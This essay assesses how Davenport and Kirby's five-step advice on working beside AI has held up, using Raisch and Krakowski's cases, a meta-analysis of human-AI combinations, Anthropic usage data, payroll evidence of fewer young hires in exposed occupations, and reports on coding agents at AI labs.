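Raisch and Krakowski's examples support Davenport and Kirby's hope that people will keep finding work beside the machine, but they do not show how many people will. The paper does not report how many recruiters or perfumers either company employed before and after the change. If automation removes 100 hours of candidate assessment a week and adds 30 hours of setting criteria and comparing finalists, the department gains new joint work but needs 70 fewer hours of labor overall.

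Raisch and Krakowski recommend that companies use both automation and augmentation and move between them. Companies that only automate lose the skills they need to change course, much as Davenport and Kirby had warned. Companies that only augment take on slow, expensive projects that often fail, and managers who have already spent heavily may keep going to justify the cost. Raisch and Krakowski would let machines work alone where they can search more widely than people, bring people in to choose among the results, and keep a person responsible for the whole process.

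Their example of a good balance is UBS's investment bank, which automated the handling of clients' requests to transfer funds. Each request had taken a banker 45 minutes, and the bankers used the time saved to develop trading strategies with another AI system. They also praise Unilever for automating the first assessment of job applicants and leaving the final selection to people. Unilever reported saving 70,000 person-days of work and £1 million a year. If both figures cover the same year, that is about £14 for each day saved, far less than a recruiter costs per day, so the figures are a poor guide to what the system achieved.

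Raisch and Krakowski chose the cases, mostly from press reports, to illustrate a theory. The cases show that augmentation can lead to automation and that automation can create joint work, but not how often either happens. Raisch and Krakowski write only that close collaboration "sometimes" allows a company to automate.

The critique is also a little unfair to Davenport and Kirby, who had written that machines take over jobs one task at a time. On that view, almost every job already contains some automation and some augmentation. Their description of stepping in included improving the software, but they did not ask what happens to the person who steps in once the software has improved enough. Raisch and Krakowski do not dispute that people and machines can achieve more together, or that an individual may do well by taking one of the five steps, but someone who steps in should expect to have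 to move again.

Raisch and Krakowski thought people would always have other work to move to, because fully automating complex management work was "impossible in the foreseeable future". They gave four main reasons. Machines have no purposes of their own, so people must set the objectives and take responsibility. Machines cannot judge matters nobody has data on, such as whether a candidate will fit in. Machines can do only the task they were trained for, and they lack human senses, emotions and social skills.

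They wrote before generative AI. The claim that a machine can do only one task has dated worst, since a single model can now draft a contract, analyse accounts and write software. The point about responsibility has lasted better because improved software does not settle whom a company or a court can hold to account. Much of the joint work at Symrise exists because the software could not set its own objectives or smell the result. If software can also do the neighbouring tasks, experts will still teach it, but automating one task will create less work for them in the next.

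## How the advice has held up since generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Davenport and Kirby had not anticipated it. When Davenport reviewed the five steps in March 2026, he still judged them mostly right. As he and Kirby had expected, most workers had stepped in, and stepping aside had become harder as AI became more capable. He thought they were "probably wrong" to recommend stepping narrowly, because almost any job has tasks that software can take over, and automating them is no longer difficult or expensive. He did not assess stepping up or stepping forward.

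Stepping in gets a good mark partly because its definition has changed. In an early talk to the Massachusetts Technology Leadership Council, Davenport described it as learning a system's strengths and weaknesses and "how and when to modify it". In 2026 he described it as keeping your regular job, learning how AI works and applying it to your tasks. An underwriter who understands chatbots and uses one to draft letters to brokers meets only the second description. Hundreds of millions of people now use generative AI at work, so stepping in on the looser definition was almost bound to become the common case. Davenport doesn't say how many people do the original, more specialised job of correcting and improving the software.

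"Beyond Automation" defined stepping aside as concentrating on what people do better than computers, such as creative and interpersonal work. Under the stricter definition used now, it means picking a job that doesn't require AI. A therapist who lets software write up session notes no longer qualifies.

Davenport may be too critical of his own advice about stepping narrowly. Cheap general-purpose software could probably handle much of the paperwork in Gary Joyal's franchise business, but Davenport and Kirby had always said that machines take over jobs one task at a time. A narrow specialist can lose several tasks and still make a living, but is no longer protected by the high cost of automation.

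Davenport's direct evidence that partnership works comes from 29 case studies of people working with AI, which he and Steve Miller collected for a later book. Almost none of these workers expected large-scale automation of their jobs soon. But he and Miller looked for people who were already collaborating effectively with AI, so the cases cannot show how often such collaboration succeeds.

Davenport was gloomier in *AI, Jobs, and Uncertainty*, a 2026 interview in Babson Thought & Action, which his own college publishes. He said augmentation "was right for about a decade". Before generative AI, most business AI helped people make better decisions, such as what price to charge, and replaced few jobs. Generative AI creates content, and agentic AI carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Much knowledge work consists of producing documents and carrying out tasks, so the years before 2022 were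 an easy test of the article's advice.

### Does the person still help?

Davenport's classic example of human–AI synergy was a 2005 freestyle chess tournament in which two amateurs with three laptops beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. The software clearly helped the amateurs, who would otherwise have had little chance against a grandmaster. It is harder to tell how much the amateurs helped the software, because the same three laptops didn't also compete without them. Chess programs have also become much stronger since 2005. A person can improve on a program only by knowing when to overrule it, and there are fewer good occasions to overrule a stronger program. The tournament is therefore poor evidence that people can still improve on the best programs.

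Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 of the 5,126 papers they started with and produced 370 separate results.

To compare results from different tasks, Vaccaro and her co-authors used a measure called Hedges' *g*. They took the human-AI combination's average score, subtracted the average score of whatever it was being compared with, and divided the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. They also made a small correction for sample size. If the AI alone scores 70 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of −0.23 means the person and the AI together score about 67.7.

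| The combination compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better alone, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better alone, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better alone, where people beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
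| The better alone, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, then, AI helped people, but an employer who cared only about the measured result would have done better to use the stronger of the two alone. The results varied widely between experiments, and the last two rows of the table explain part of the variation. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

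This suggests that people who step in to check software may do more harm than good with their corrections once it improves enough to outperform them. The experiments compared different tasks and did not follow one worker as the software improved, but the results fit what the article's critics would predict. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that showing people an explanation of the AI's answer made no significant difference on average. Davenport and Kirby had advised people who step in to learn how the software reaches its decisions.

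The experiments are a much weaker test of the other kind of augmentation, in which people and machines do separate tasks. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but far too uncertain to rely on.

The studies also end in June 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared, and only 34 of the 370 results concern creating content. Vaccaro argued in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that generative AI suits collaboration better than earlier systems because a person can draft, edit and rework something with it. That may well be true, but AI has also become much better at working alone, which raises the standard a person and AI together have to beat.

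In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) give another reason for thinking the average is too pessimistic. They reexamined the 74 papers and found that a typical participant had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never learned which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions that gave people this feedback. The average *g* was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. When people also saw the AI's explanations, the difference was larger, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about those ten papers may explain the difference.

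It is a fair objection to the laboratory evidence that workers have years to learn a system's weaknesses. But many jobs give poor feedback. An underwriter may wait years to find out whether a policy was a mistake, and never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have made a claim. Workers can also learn to defer to the system. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that when people had useful signals to learn from, they learned to go along with an AI that was better than they were. This brings their joint performance closer to the AI's own, but it doesn't give the employer a reason to keep paying the person.

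### What employers chose

The article's second premise was that employers would prefer augmentation. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its AI model Claude, provides the best-known figures on this. In early 2025, Anthropic classified 57% of conversations as augmentation, in which the user works with Claude on a task or learns from it, and 43% as automation. Its June 2026 report defined an automated conversation as one in which the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no input (Anthropic, 2026).

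Anthropic reported that by September 2025, use of Claude's website was split about evenly between automation and augmentation, while 77% of business use through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, was automation. Some of that gap arises because when a program sends requests to Claude, there is often no person in the conversation to collaborate with. Anthropic (2026) found that by February 2026 augmentation had increased slightly on both the website and the API.

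These percentages are only a rough guide to employers' intentions, because about 35% of weekday conversations in the June report, and nearly half of weekend ones, were personal. The labels also describe conversations rather than jobs. A manager who asks Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual counts as automating, though this doesn't threaten anyone's job.

The June report has no new overall split, but it shows how much users' involvement depends on the tool. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat products but a single instruction in Claude Code, which lets the model work through long tasks by itself. Anthropic also found that people stayed involved where the work was most valuable, which favours Davenport and Kirby. Users took about one and a half times as many turns in work that belongs to better-paid occupations as in work from the worst-paid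 third.

Interviews with employers address the question more directly. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Because they were customers talking to their supplier, they may have preferred to discuss reorganisation rather than job cuts. The Burning Glass Institute's *Beyond the Binary*, an analysis of millions of job postings, found automation and augmentation in the same roles at the same time, as one would expect from Raisch and Krakowski's argument.

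Some employers have cut jobs and given AI as the reason. Davenport told Babson that only 2% of companies announcing such cuts had the technology in place to do the work, and that most were acting in anticipation. This is reassuring about the technology's effect so far, but employers' willingness to cut staff before they had a replacement is less so.

In the *Harvard Business Review* article *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win*, De Neve, Hancock and Niederhoffer (2026) argue that automation promises quicker returns but may ultimately lead to decline. Davenport warned of the same downward spiral ten years earlier. The quicker returns still make automation hard to argue against, because a manager may have moved on by the time the decline comes.

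### Fewer beginners

The third premise, that there would be enough jobs for people alongside the machines, has held up for experienced workers but looks doubtful for young ones. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from the American company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, and compared employment in November 2022 and June 2026.

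They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left employment of young workers in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

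Employers produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, according to the labels in Anthropic's index. Where people mostly use it to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, more easily than knowledge gained from practice. This fits Autor's account of codifiable tasks, but it is bad news for new graduates, who have mostly textbook knowledge to offer.

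AI may not be the whole cause. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from about 18 percentage points to 9. Some of the difference in trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in *No Widespread Displacement*, their summary of the new results, that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they set up the calculation. But the gap kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

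Davenport cited an earlier version of this work in his March review as a good example of careful observation, but warned against generalising from "a couple of jobs". Some beginners, such as digital marketers, were doing well. The August 2026 results make the warning less persuasive, because the pattern now extends well beyond software. Davenport had already worried about beginners for years. In *AI and the Entry-Level Problem*, he describes meeting a technology executive from a large financial company that was considering replacing its pyramid of staff with a "diamond" of few beginners, more experts in the middle and the same number of senior executives. He asked her where the experts would come from if the company hired so few beginners, and she didn't know.

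A diamond-shaped workforce, with few juniors, takes years to produce a shortage of senior staff. Suppose an insurer needs ten new senior underwriters a year, and one trainee in five stays long enough to become one, so it has to hire fifty trainees a year. If software lets it manage with thirty, it saves twenty salaries at once, but about ten years later it gets only six new senior underwriters a year. Employment among experienced workers would look healthy for most of that time.

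Some regular users of Claude share this worry. In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 of them, 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60%. The sample leans heavily towards programmers and managers. The payroll data suggest that the people hurt most so far are would-be juniors who were never hired, rather than the junior colleagues these users worry about.

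The five steps in "Beyond Automation" are less useful to someone just starting a career. Four of them assume either a job to adapt or enough expertise to sell. Only stepping forward, which means building the machines, was open to a talented graduate straight from university.

### The builders

AI companies are now automating parts of that work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much coding agents, programs that write and run software on their own, are speeding up the company's research. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

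Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, and 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers a finished model's answers to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's view that people are "still central to AI development". The figures are consistent with this view, since agents needed help with, or failed at, more than half of the tasks in both time bands. However, OpenAI was describing October 2026, and the success rate on the shorter tasks had doubled in seven months.

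The job has changed for the builders who remain. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Junior posts also made up a smaller share of its technical hiring than before. A growing company can hire more junior people even as their share falls, but the finding is awkward for graduates who followed the advice to step forward.

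Output per person rose, and people's attention became the limit on what AI agents could achieve. Even employees outside technical roles would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many employees now build tools to keep track of the agents, which is close to what Davenport and Kirby first meant by "stepping in". The article's advice to future builders stressed technical knowledge, but Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers were putting more weight on judgment and the ability to work independently, and less on technical expertise.
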